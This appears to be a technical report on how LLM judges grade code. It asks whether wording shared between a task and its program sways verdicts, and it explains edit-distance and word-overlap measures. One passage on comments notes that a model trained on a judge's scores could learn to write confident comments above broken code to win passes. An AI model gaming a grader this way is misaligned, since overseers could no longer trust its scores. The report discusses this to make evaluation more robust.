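# LLM Judges of Code: Testing Whether Overlap Between Task Text and Solution Sways the Grade

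## How a language model grades a program, and where text overlap comes in

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an answer, in this case a program. The model reads the task text (the natural-language problem statement that the programmer worked from) and the submitted code, then judges whether the code meets the statement's requirements. Most set-ups don't run the code. LLM judging has spread quickly. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 software-engineering studies that used LLM judges, the earliest from 2023, and 27 of them graded generated code.

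A task and the program written for it often share text. For example, a program that sorts words will probably contain the word "word". Surface overlap means the characters, words or passages that the code shares with the task text, or with anything else in the judge's prompt. A judge might respond to this overlap instead of to whether the program works. Working programs also tend to share wording with their tasks, so the grades alone don't show which of the two the judge responded to.

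### What the judge receives and returns

He et al. define a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (one candidate alone, two compared, or a longer list), the criteria, the item to grade, and an optional reference, which for code is a program known to solve the task. The output is a score, a ranking or a choice of the best candidate, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions. This definition leaves the task text implicit. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, make it explicit by writing the judge as f(c, t), where c is the code and t is the task description. Their notation suits this report better because the overlap in question is between c and t.

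A judge prompt can be very short:

```
Does the program solve the task? Reply with Yes or No only.

Task:
Sort the letters inside each word of a sentence.
Keep the words and the spaces in their original order.

Program:
def sort_letters(sentence):
    return " ".join(sorted(word) for word in sentence.split(" "))

Answer:
```

The layout resembles the plainest prompt that Tong and Zhang tried, and the bug comes from one of their examples. The right answer is No because, in Python, `sorted(word)` returns a list of letters and `join` accepts only strings, so the program crashes on every input. Changing `sorted(word)` to `"".join(sorted(word))` fixes it. Every name in the program comes from the task text, and a hurried human reviewer could easily answer Yes.

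Other judges return more than one word. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models the same requirement and code under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second added an explanation, and the third added a corrected program as well. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, graded 517 submissions from a programming contest track that allowed AI tools. Their judges returned a probability that the contest system would accept the program, scores from 1 to 5 for the algorithm and for robustness, and a short rationale. A probability is useful for studying overlap because it can reveal an effect too small to change a verdict, but the scale may be coarser than it looks, as one of their judges used only 8 distinct values.

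Some judges choose between two programs instead. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark that compared 26 LLM judges on pairs of good and bad responses without executing the responses. A judge's choice could depend on how much more one candidate overlaps with the task text than the other. Order matters too. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* that judges often gave inconsistent answers after the two responses swapped places.

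In most of the studies here, grading is reference-free: the judge has no known-good program to compare against. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave the judge the description, the function signature and the candidate, but no reference, because a code reviewer would not normally have one. Grading is harder without a reference. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge and a plain prompt, Tong and Zhang measured 76% accuracy on introductory coding tasks with a reference and 65% without one.

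People often grade a program by running it, but somebody has to write thorough tests and configure an environment for them. Tong and Zhang mention web scraping, where a tester must build stand-ins for the outside systems the program interacts with. Tests also don't measure readability or how close a failed attempt came to working.

### Execution verdicts and the two errors

An execution verdict, the pass or fail result of running a program against tests, is the ground truth for scoring a judge. In the contest data of Amin and colleagues, the system accepted 158 of the 517 submissions, returned "wrong answer" for 192, stopped 147 for exceeding the time limit and could not compile the other 20. These verdicts are objective but coarse, since a program with one small mistake and a program with no workable idea can both get "wrong answer".

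A judge can then make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a program that the execution verdict fails, and false rejection is failing a program that it passes. The two need separate counts because some judges err more towards acceptance and others towards rejection. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests and rejected 28% of those that passed. On Python it erred more towards rejection, accepting 35% of the failing functions and rejecting 54% of the passing ones. Jin and Chen tested GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and found that with a yes-or-no prompt it accepted only 2.4% of buggy programs and rejected 26% of correct ones. Asking for an explanation brought false acceptance to zero and raised false rejection to 58.5%.

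These are older models, and a current judge will have different rates. But any judge's tendency to accept or reject too often affects how overlap changes its accuracy. If shared wording makes a judge more likely to answer Yes, a lenient judge will accept more incorrect programs. A judge that rejects too much could wrongly reject fewer correct programs, and its overall accuracy might even improve. A judge can therefore have good overall accuracy and still be strongly influenced by overlap.

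The ground truth also contains errors. Crupi and colleagues checked the tests of CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems, before using them. The benchmark's own solution failed in 59 problems. A function with an empty body passed in nine Java problems, and a dummy such as `return 0` passed in 17 more. They excluded all of these problems, along with one Python problem where a dummy also passed.

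Larger and better-known test sets have the same problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about one in five. One issue required code to convert a password to a string, but the original test only tried passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Tests can also be too strict. Some of the tests that the team's own model first generated required incidental details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and the team had to loosen them so that valid alternatives could pass.

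*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found about 6,000 competitive programming submissions whose known correctness label disagreed with the result of a dataset's weaker tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) treats a test set as a classifier and measures how many known-correct programs it passes and how many known-incorrect ones it fails. That seems the right approach, because a weak test set distorts both of the judge's error counts. If a broken program passes the tests and the judge correctly rejects it, that grade is counted as a false rejection. If the judge wrongly accepts the program, the grade is counted as correct, so the error counts miss it even if overlap misled the judge.

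Text matching can also cause errors in recording the verdict. Amin and colleagues at first searched each saved results page for the verdict, but on one problem many contestants had named a variable `accepted`, and the search matched the variable. When they read the verdict from the proper field instead, 35 submissions changed from accepted to not accepted.

### Five things that "overlap" can mean

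People use the word for several different relations between texts, and these would not all move a verdict the same way.

Part of a program may come straight from the task text, which often includes starter code or a function signature, plus sample inputs with their expected outputs. Crupi and colleagues put the signature in the prompt beside a candidate that was meant to implement it, so some overlap was there by design. Overlap that every submission shares equally can't explain why the judge passed one and failed another, though it makes up more of a short program than of a long one. Copied sample data is a greater risk, because a program that stores the sample inputs and prints the matching outputs agrees with every example in the task text but solves nothing else. A judge that relies on the examples would wrongly accept it. Unchanged starter code should make the judge more likely to reject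 a program, since the code is visibly unfinished.

A program can also share vocabulary with the task text through its names and comments. A controlled experiment in search tested a similar kind of overlap. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) took passages that both human assessors and LLMs had labelled as not relevant to a query and added one sentence to the start of each. Sentences that shared individual words with the query, but not its meaning, raised the relevance labels. When the whole query was inserted, the model Gemma rated most of these passages perfectly relevant, while the ratings from Mistral and Qwen changed relatively little. Relevance depends largely on topic, which words indicate fairly well, but a single character can determine whether a program works. The result therefore only suggests which errors to look for when LLMs grade code, namely accepting broken programs with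 well-chosen names and perhaps rejecting correct programs whose variables are all single letters.

Context, meaning any text in the prompt besides the task and the code, may already contain the submission. Amin and colleagues gave their judges logs of the participants' conversations with AI tools in some conditions. If an AI tool wrote the program, the log contains all of it, so the overlap is nearly total. But the remarks around the duplicate code, rather than the code itself, would probably bias the grade. An assistant's assurance that the solution handles every case pushes the judge toward acceptance, while a participant's later complaint that it timed out pushes the judge toward rejection and reveals the verdict. Amin and colleagues therefore cut the log at the point where the submitted code first appears, which they could locate for 369 of the 517 submissions.

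Closeness to a reference solution is measured between two programs, without using the task text. Tong and Zhang scored several answers to the letter-sorting task with BLEU, a metric that counts short word sequences shared with a reference. Their version of the crashing program scored 0.779 because it is the reference with one call missing, while a correct program that builds each word in a loop scored 0.231. An LLM judge given a reference could make the same mistake, accepting a near-copy with a bug and rejecting a correct program that takes a different approach. There is some sign of this on a set of Python tasks with human usefulness ratings, where the GPT-3.5 judge's scores with a plain prompt correlated less with the human ratings when it had the reference (a rank correlation of 0.357, against 0.465 without). Tong and Zhang suspect that the model focused too much on differences between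 the two programs.

Leaving the reference out of the prompt mostly removes this route, though a model may have memorized a published solution during training. That risk was lower for Amin and colleagues because their contest problems were new and the submissions never became public.

The last relation involves no shared words. Take a task text that reads "Start a counter at zero. Go through the list and add one whenever an item exceeds the limit." Now take this program:

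```
c = 0
for x in xs:
    c += x > m
```

The two have no words in common, so a lexical distance (a number for how different two texts are as strings or sets of words) would be high. Yet the program is a line-by-line translation of the pseudocode, and a judge could match each line to its sentence without working out what the whole program does. The judge would usually be right to accept the program, because a faithful translation of correct pseudocode is a correct program. But this kind of matching fails when the steps leave out a case that the rest of the statement requires, and it could count against a correct program that uses a different method. Some judges may make the matching easier. One method, described by He and colleagues, has the model turn code into pseudocode before grading it, so that syntax does not get in the way.

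### When shared words are good evidence

Overlap can still be legitimate. A good programmer asked to sort the letters in a sentence names variables `letters` and `sentence`, and a contest program that must print "IMPOSSIBLE" has to contain that word. A submission that has nothing in common with its task may well be the answer to a different one, so a judge could reasonably treat the lack of overlap as a sign of a problem.

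Overlap can then act as a confounder, a property linked to both the judge's verdict and the program's correctness. In an invented example, 60 of 100 submissions use the task's vocabulary, and 45 of those pass their tests. The other 40 avoid it, and 10 of those pass. A judge that accepts every submission that uses the vocabulary, without looking at the logic, agrees with the tests on 75 submissions, the 45 it rightly accepts and the 30 it rightly rejects. Its errors show that it relies on vocabulary, since it accepts all 15 broken programs that use the task's words and rejects all 10 working programs that don't. The 75% accuracy alone would look like moderate skill at reading code.

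Real judges are surely not this crude, and many of their errors have other causes. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable counterexample, and in another 14% it invented a requirement. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, so these explanations cannot rule out overlap as a cause.

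A verdict is due to overlap if the judge would have given a different verdict to a program that behaved identically but shared more or less wording with the rest of the prompt. A single grade is not enough to establish this, because it doesn't include the judge's verdict on the other program.

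## Deciding what text the judge sees beside the code

The judge's prompt determines which overlaps can affect the grade. The judge can't respond to wording that the program shares with the task if the prompt leaves out the task text, or find the program in the participant's chat log if the prompt leaves out the log. But the judge needs a description of what the program should do, and that description is the same text the program overlaps with. The prompt writer has to decide what to include before anyone measures overlap, because the distance between a program and a chat log is irrelevant to a judge that never received the log.

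Amin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this choice, because they had LLM judges grade the same contest submissions with different text beside the code.

### The contest study

The AI-permitted track ran in parallel with the finals of PC Koshien, a Japanese programming contest. Fifteen participants attempted the 13 official problems under the official time limits. Amin and colleagues call each pairing of a participant with a problem a trajectory. The data cover 184 of the 195 possible trajectories and 517 submissions. At least half of the trajectories contain a single submission, and the longest contains 30. Participants solved the problem on the first submission in 60% of trajectories and by the tenth in 84%.

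The four judges ran on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. One measure for comparing their probability estimates with the execution verdicts was ROC-AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen accepted program a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. ROC-AUC doesn't require a cut-off between acceptance and rejection, which is useful because the judges used the probability scale very differently. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, the best cut-off on the validation data was 0.01 for Claude and 0.99 for Gemini.

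In the revised version, from October 2026, Amin and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling whole clusters of related submissions, since 30 attempts by one person at one problem are far from independent. Even so, the study has only 13 task texts, so it provides limited evidence about how the wording of a task affects grades.

The study has three input conditions, which differ in how much of the participant's conversation with AI tools the judge sees. BLIND omits the conversation and NONBLIND includes it. PREFIX12K, going by its name, seems to include only the first 12,000 characters of the log, which would match the cap on logs in the first version.

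### Why the log needs cutting

In the first version, Amin and colleagues found the log timestamps too unreliable to match messages with submissions, so they joined all of a participant's logs into one text and attached it to every submission by that participant. A judge grading a failed first attempt could therefore see the conversation in which the participant later fixed it. Or it might see only text about other problems, because each participant had up to 13 problems and the length cap left room for only part of a long log.

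The logs also contained the answers. If the logs were left uncut, the judge would see a verbatim copy of 71% of the programs it has to grade, even though the first version reported a very large lexical distance between the logs and the code.

The copy itself mainly shows where the program came from. The judge might trust a program written by an AI tool more or less than one a participant wrote by hand. The text after the copy is more damaging. If the log continues with two revised programs for the same problem, the judge can infer that the submitted one probably failed, even if nobody in the conversation mentions a verdict. Removing the verdict field from the judge's input, as Amin and colleagues did from the beginning, doesn't prevent this inference.

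Cutting the log where the submitted code first appears removes the copy and everything after it. This is a sensible rule, and better than a fixed-length prefix, which can include the submission if the participant obtained it early in the conversation. But it leaves some problems in place:

- An assistant's assurance that the code works often comes just before the code, so the cut keeps it.
- Earlier drafts survive. When a participant fixes one line and resubmits, the log before the cut can contain the previous program, which is the same text except for that line.
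- An exact search misses a copy in which the participant renamed a variable or changed the spacing. So the 148 submissions without a match are not necessarily absent from the logs. Some may be there in slightly different form.
- A participant who struggled will tend to have a longer conversation before the final code, so even the length of the remaining text may tell the judge something about the likely verdict.

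Anyone who copies this design has to decide what to do with submissions like those 148. Giving the judge the whole log risks showing it a near-copy of the submission, and dropping the submissions could change the sample, because hand-edited programs may pass at a different rate from pasted ones. Grading them without a log seems safest, provided the analysis keeps them separate from the rest. Otherwise, comparing submissions with and without logs would partly compare code pasted unchanged with code edited by hand.

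### What the problem statement changed

Of the judge's inputs, the task text had the largest effect. In the first version of the study, the request sent to the judge contained the program, its language, the participant's log and a problem identifier, but not the problem statement. Because the problems were new, the judges couldn't have known from the identifier what a program was supposed to do unless the participant had pasted the statement into the chat.

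When Amin and colleagues supplied the statement in place of the identifier, the judges' ROC-AUC rose by between 0.130 (95% interval 0.061 to 0.202) and 0.295 (0.214 to 0.381). In the revised study Gemini reached 0.769, so it would rank the accepted submission above the rejected one in about 77 of 100 random pairs. These judges are older than the best current models, so the scores are probably out of date, but a newer judge would still need information about the task.

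The statement also changed which submissions the judges preferred. The rank correlation between the ordering with the identifier and the ordering with the statement was only 0.2617 (0.123 to 0.391), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This covers the three judges whose underlying model stayed the same; with all four, the correlation was 0.3021. The same model therefore behaves almost like a different judge when it sees the statement, so the result of testing its sensitivity to overlap under one prompt shouldn't be assumed to hold under another.

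The most obvious reason the statement helped so much is that it contains the requirements. It also contains the limits on input size, which a judge needs to tell whether a slow algorithm will finish in time. These limits matter a lot in this contest, where about two in five failed submissions were too slow.

A judge that reads the problem statement can also tell how hard the problem is, and could assign a lower probability of being correct to every program submitted for a hard one. Across 13 problems of varying difficulty, this would raise ROC-AUC even if the judge ignored the code. Computing ROC-AUC within each problem would remove this advantage, although some problems may have too few accepted or rejected programs for a stable estimate.

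Overlap could also explain part of the gain. A judge given only an identifier has no task wording to compare with the program. The statement supplies both the requirements and the shared vocabulary, so if working programs share more of that vocabulary, a judge that only matched words would also improve. The comparison therefore shows that the statement matters, but not whether judges check programs against the requirements or match words.

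### What the chat logs added

Amin and colleagues draw three main findings about their judges, and none of them is that the chat logs helped. The first version does show that the logs were a poor substitute for the statement. With the log and the identifier, the four judges had ROC-AUCs between 0.425 and 0.594 on 36 held-out submissions, which is close to guessing. They also agreed with each other on whether to accept or reject a submission barely more often than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

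Those numbers are rough, because the sample was only 36 submissions and the first version still contained the verdicts that the text search had misread. But they give no reason to expect a long conversation to make up for missing requirements. A log also adds copies, assurances and hints about the verdict, so the case for including one is weak when the only question is whether the program works. The case is stronger when the researcher wants to grade how the participant worked with the AI tool, because the program alone can't show that.

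### Judges that rank well and judges that notice defects

Amin and colleagues also tested the judges on accepted programs that they had altered. They injected a single defect into each program and compared how the judges responded to the defects and to control edits that preserve the program's behaviour. A judge that reads the code properly should lower its score for the defect and leave it about the same for the control.

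Every judge detected defects injected into working programs to some degree, but the ranking differed from the one on ordinary submissions. Claude was clearly better than Gemini at detection, scoring 0.838 (0.806 to 0.871) against 0.751 (0.719 to 0.783). On ordinary submissions, Gemini had a nominally higher ROC-AUC, 0.769 (0.719 to 0.817) against Claude's 0.699 (0.633 to 0.763), but Amin and colleagues treat that difference as too uncertain to separate them.

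One possible reason is that the two tests measure different abilities. A judge can rank submissions from many problems partly by recognising hard problems or careless programmers. That doesn't help in the detection test, where the defective program and its control both derive from the same accepted submission. The two programs also share nearly the same wording with the task, so a judge that relied on wording alone could hardly tell them apart. The detection score is therefore more informative about code reading than the ROC-AUC, though it covers only the kinds of defect that the researchers injected.

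Two gaps limit what the test shows about which text to give the judge. Amin and colleagues leave checks with participant context to future work, so we don't yet know whether a judge would miss more defects with a reassuring chat log beside the program. They also leave confirming the defects by execution to future work. If an injected change left a program still able to pass, a judge that rightly kept its score high would appear to have missed a defect.

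A separate analysis of the real submissions found no relation between the size of a revision and how much the judges' scores improved (a rank correlation of 0.0007).

### Comments and explanations

Text beside the code can also come from inside the submission. Take this correct solution to the letter-sorting task from the previous section:

```
# Sort the letters inside each word
def f(s):
    return " ".join("".join(sorted(w)) for w in s.split(" "))
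```

The comment repeats the first six words of the task text. Without it, the only whole word the program shares with the task is the Python keyword `in`. Stripping comments would therefore remove nearly all of the surface overlap without changing what the program does, but it would also remove any useful information the comments contain.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on this. The benchmark covers code generation, code repair and writing unit tests. Each item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. Of the 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy at 82%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 80%. Most of the models that don't reason at length before answering stayed below 60%, while the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B (66%) beat specialised judges with 70 billion parameters. Difficulty mattered a great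 deal, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on code generation falling from 99% on easy problems to 62% on hard ones.

When Jiang and colleagues first released the benchmark in 2025, they also tested how removing text from the responses affects the judges' accuracy. They gave 12 judges the code generation items in three forms: the full response with its explanation, the code alone, and the code without comments. Three models wrote the programs. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 judges in percent.

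| Text the judge received | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 65.4 | 69.4 | same as code | 71.4 |
| Code with comments | 62.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Code without comments | 60.8 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 69.3 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that judges do better with the full, unprocessed response, and described the loss from removing comments as significant. Ten of the 12 judges lost accuracy without comments, and 11 did better with the full response than with the code alone. But on average, removing comments lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and adding the explanation raised it by about one point.

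Nearly all of the overall gain from explanations comes from programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gain was 3.3 points. Explanations made almost no difference for programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically returned only code, so there was no explanation to add. Perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations described its algorithms more clearly, or expressed more doubt when the program was wrong.

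The strongest judges benefited least from the added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the full response (80.6%) than with the code alone (82.0%), and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without comments (79.3%) than with them (78.0%). Two judges and differences this small don't establish much, but they make it plausible that explanations mainly help judges that struggle to follow the code. If so, removing explanations should do little harm to current models' judgments.

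Keeping everything also calls for caution because average accuracy on honest text is the wrong measure to rely on when the writer gains from a pass. The models in this experiment wrote the text that came with their programs, and nobody was trying to fool the judge. But a student who knows that an LLM grades the work has a reason to write a confident comment above a broken function, and a model trained on a judge's scores could learn to do the same. The published version of the benchmark lists misleading comments among the changes that destabilise judges, and *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that names and comments can sway them.

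Stripping comments needs some care. In Python, a docstring (the description at the top of a function) is a string, not a comment, so a tool that removes only comments will leave it in. In C++, a crude search for `//` will cut a line in half if the program prints a web address. It is safer to remove comments with a parser and then rerun the tests to confirm that the execution verdict hasn't changed.

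### A second program in the prompt

A prompt with two candidates also shows the judge the competing program. Jiang and colleagues compared this format with one in which the judge scored each program alone from 1 to 5. When scored alone, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied, depending on the judge.

When the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored programs separately, it gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the incorrect one in 7%, with the rest tied. Breaking the ties at random would give about 69% accuracy, but the model reached 77% when it compared both programs directly. Direct comparison therefore seems to help the judge detect differences, as well as forcing it to choose.

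It also makes the judge sensitive to the order of the two candidates. Swapping them changed accuracy by up to 14 points, far more than keeping or removing comments did. An overlap study that uses pairs has to run each pair in both orders, or a preference for the second position may look like a preference for shared wording. Pairs are also a poor match for the usual execution verdict, which is about one program. If both candidates fail their tests, a judge that has to choose one can't give the right answer.

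### The choices in order

For a study of whether overlap affects correctness grades, the following order seems reasonable. Each choice limits the ones after it.

1. Give the judge the complete problem statement, including input limits and examples. The price is that task wording can now influence the grade, and the researcher has to test whether it does. An identifier avoids that problem only by making the judge much worse at the job.
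2. Have it grade one program at a time and return a probability. This loses the benefit of direct comparison and will produce ties, so small effects of wording may require more submissions to detect.
3. Leave out chat logs and other context unless the grade is supposed to cover the process as well as the program. A study that needs them should cut them before the first appearance of the code, search for near-copies as well as exact ones, and also grade every submission without the log. That doubles the number of judge calls and still leaves earlier drafts in the prompt.
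4. Keep the comments if the judge will receive them in real use, and grade a stripped copy alongside. This again adds a call per program. If only one version is affordable and the author has a motive to impress the judge, losing a point or so of accuracy is probably worth it.

The researcher should save the exact text sent to the judge, whatever it includes. Amin and colleagues capped both the log and the code at 12,000 characters in their first version, and such a cap can cut off the end of a long file without warning. A distance computed on the original files would then include text that the judge never received.

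## Measuring lexical distance between a task and a program

The researcher should measure the lexical distance between the code exactly as the judge received it and the task text, including any input limits, examples and starter code. Both texts should come from the saved prompt. A chat log or other context should be compared with the code separately, because a single figure for the whole prompt wouldn't show whether the program uses the task's vocabulary or appears in full in the log.

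The researcher then normalizes the texts, splits them into units such as characters or words, computes one or more measures and looks at how the values spread over the submissions. Each step involves choices that can change the result a lot, even for a one-line program:

```
Task: Return the sum of the even numbers in the list nums.
Code: def sum_even(nums): return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)
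```

The program is correct. The task text has 52 characters and the code has 61.

### Preparing the texts

Normalizing the text removes differences that the measure should ignore. Lowercasing, for example, lets "Return" match `return`. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* assumes a parser that reduces each document to a standard sequence of units, ignoring details such as capitalization, punctuation and formatting.

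Spacing affects any measure that counts characters. Turning one tab into four spaces takes four edits, so two copies of a program with different indentation can look quite far apart. *CROCODIL* (2026), which measures how much language models change when they edit Rust programs, runs both versions through the formatter rustfmt and strips comments and blank lines before comparing them. A code formatter can't handle English prose, so for a task and a program it is simpler to replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks in both texts with a single space.

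For the word measures below, a word is an unbroken run of letters, so digits and symbols drop out. Programmers join words to make names, so the researcher has to split both `sum_even` and `sumEven` into "sum" and "even". Without this step, most function names will match nothing. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that the function's exact name occurred in only 2 of 600 natural-language descriptions of code.

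These rules give nine distinct words for each text:

- Task: return, the, sum, of, even, numbers, in, list, nums
- Code: def, sum, even, nums, return, x, for, in, if

The texts share five of them: return, sum, even, in and nums.

### Normalized edit distance

The Levenshtein distance LD(s, t) is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text s into text t. Normalized edit distance (NED) divides it by the length of the longer text. Amin and colleagues write it as

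$$\mathrm{NED}(s,t)=\frac{\mathrm{LD}(s,t)}{\max(1,|s|,|t|)}$$

where the 1 only prevents division by zero when both texts are empty. Identical texts score 0, and texts with no character in common score 1.

Other work reports the same quantity as a similarity, 1 − NED. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) does this for code, alongside Jaccard similarity. Some authors and software libraries use both lengths in the denominator instead of only the longer one, so a report should state its formula.

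To find the fewest edits, a program fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of s and the first j characters of t. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

$$D(i,j)=\min\bigl\{\,D(i-1,j-1)+c,\;\; 1+D(i-1,j),\;\; 1+D(i,j-1)\,\bigr\}$$

where c is 0 if the two current characters are equal and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to keeping or replacing a character, deleting one, and inserting one. This is the table for turning "sum" into "nums":

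| | (empty) | n | u | m | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| u | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom-right cell gives the minimum number of edits, which is two (replacing the "s" with "n" and adding an "s" at the end), so NED is 2/4, or 0.5.

For the whole task and program, the distance is 46, which gives an NED of 46/61, or 0.75. That looks high, given that more than half of the program's words also appear in the task. The main reason is that edit distance can only match characters that come in the same order in both texts, and the program uses the shared words in a different order. One of the shortest sets of edits leaves 17 characters unchanged. Five of these are spaces, and the "um" of the task's "sum" is matched with the "um" of `nums`. NED therefore misses most of the real overlap here and counts some accidental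 overlap.

Accidental matches can make up a large part of a character-level score. Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers with the correct ones in *HeQ*, a Hebrew reading test for language models. The average similarity was 0.233 when measured by characters and 0.019 when measured by whole words. Unrelated texts will therefore usually have an NED well below 1.

A distance of 0.75 between an English sentence and a line of Python is unremarkable, given how far apart two versions of the same program can be. Amin and colleagues apply NED only to successive versions of the same kind of text, and half of the revisions in their contest data changed the code by more than 0.51. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) had GPT-4 repair the same faulty programs repeatedly. Even at the setting meant to give the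 least variation, its repairs of a breadth-first search had an average similarity of 0.40, a distance of 0.60.

### Why a copied program can look distant

NED has a further problem when the texts differ in length. Suppose the shorter text has m characters and the longer has n. A substitution leaves the length unchanged, and an insertion or deletion changes it by one. Any set of edits that turns one text into the other therefore contains at least n − m insertions or deletions, so

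$$\mathrm{NED}\ \ge\ \frac{n-m}{n}\ =\ 1-\frac{m}{n}$$

A 300-character program copied verbatim from a 1,200-character task text has a distance of 900, because deleting the other 900 characters leaves exactly the program. Its NED is 900/1,200, or 0.75, which is the lowest score any 300-character program could get against that text. The even-numbers program, which copies no passage, also scores 0.75.

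The lowest possible distance rises with the length of the other text. A 300-character program compared with a 12,000-character chat log can't score below 0.975, even if the log contains the whole program verbatim.

The choice of programming language also changes the floor. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, collected 7,735 accepted solutions to 961 contest problems in 11 languages, keeping the shortest solution for each problem and language. Mean length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to about 1,700 in Rust. Against a 1,700-character problem statement, the floor would be 0.84 for a Python program of average length and 0 for a Rust one. Researchers who mix languages in a study could easily mistake this effect of length for a difference in wording.

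Replacing NED with a similarity computed from a model's internal representations doesn't necessarily help. In one of the three models that Diera and colleagues studied, a programming language's apparent closeness to English correlated with its mean program length, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.96. To address this, they compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Subtracting the floor from NED fails as a correction on long texts. NED equals the floor whenever the program's characters all occur in the longer text in the right order, with any amount of other text between them. A 12,000-character log will contain many of a short program's characters in order, scattered through unrelated text. An unrelated program can therefore score close to the floor, almost as low as a copied one.

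A better correction is to compare the program with passages of its own length. To look for benchmark solutions in training data, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, slid a window the length of the solution along each file, one character at a time, and kept the highest similarities. In the example of the copied program there are 901 such windows, and one of them contains the program itself, at distance 0. Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching the Python files of one training set for the solutions of one benchmark takes 520,000 processor hours, but comparing one program with one task text takes very little time.

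### Word overlap and containment

Word measures avoid accidental letter matches and don't depend on where in the text a word occurs. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts, the Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that occur in either text:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The even-numbers task and program share 5 of 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.38. If the tokenizer doesn't split `sum_even`, they share 4 of 14, or 0.29. This setting lowers the score by about a quarter, and many papers don't mention it.

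Jaccard similarity also depends on length, because each new word in the task text makes the denominator larger. If the copied program contains 30 distinct words and the task text around it brings the total to 150, the similarity is 0.20, lower than for the even-numbers program.

Containment fixes this by dividing by the size of the program alone. Broder introduced it for documents because, in his view, standard string distances such as Levenshtein don't capture the idea that one document is "roughly contained" in another. He also defines it for sequences of words. Let G<sub>w</sub>(d) be the set of all runs of w consecutive words in a text d. The containment of the code in the task text is

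$$C_w(\text{code},\text{task})=\frac{|G_w(\text{code})\cap G_w(\text{task})|}{|G_w(\text{code})|}$$

With w = 1, the containment of the program in the task is the share of the program's distinct words that also occur in the task, here 5/9, or 0.56. A program copied verbatim from the task scores 1 for every w, however long the surrounding text is. The reverse measure, the containment of the task in the program, would again shrink as the task text grew.

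Larger values of w distinguish shared passages from shared vocabulary. The even-numbers program has 12 two-word sequences, such as "sum even" and "in nums", and the task text has 10. None of them match, so the two-word containment is 0 even though the program shares words with the task.

Choosing w is a compromise between capturing word order and tolerating small edits. With w = 1, shuffling the program's words leaves the score unchanged. With a large w, one altered word breaks up to w sequences. If a copied program has 60 words and all its five-word sequences are different, changing a word near the middle breaks 5 of the 56 sequences and lowers containment from 1 to 0.91. Renaming a variable that occurs ten times could break most of the sequences.

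Another choice is whether to count repeated words once or every time. Broder allows both. If repeats count, the even-numbers program has 13 words, of which 5 can be paired with a word in the task, so containment falls to 0.38. It falls partly because the program uses `x` three times. Counting each word once seems preferable here, because how often a program repeats a variable is weak evidence of how much it took from the task.

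For large collections, researchers often estimate these measures from small samples of each text's words or sequences. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* uses one such method, MinHash, to estimate Jaccard similarity. Broder warns that sampled estimates of containment are error-prone when a very short document is compared with a much longer one, which is the case for a program and a chat log. A few hundred submissions are quick to measure exactly, so there is no reason to sample.

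### The longest shared passage

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both texts. A table similar to the one for edit distance finds it. Let L(i, j) be the length of the shared run that ends at character i of s and character j of t:

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if } s_i=t_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

L is 0 along the border of the table, and its largest value is the length of the longest common substring. Dividing that length by the length of the code gives the share of the program that the substring covers.

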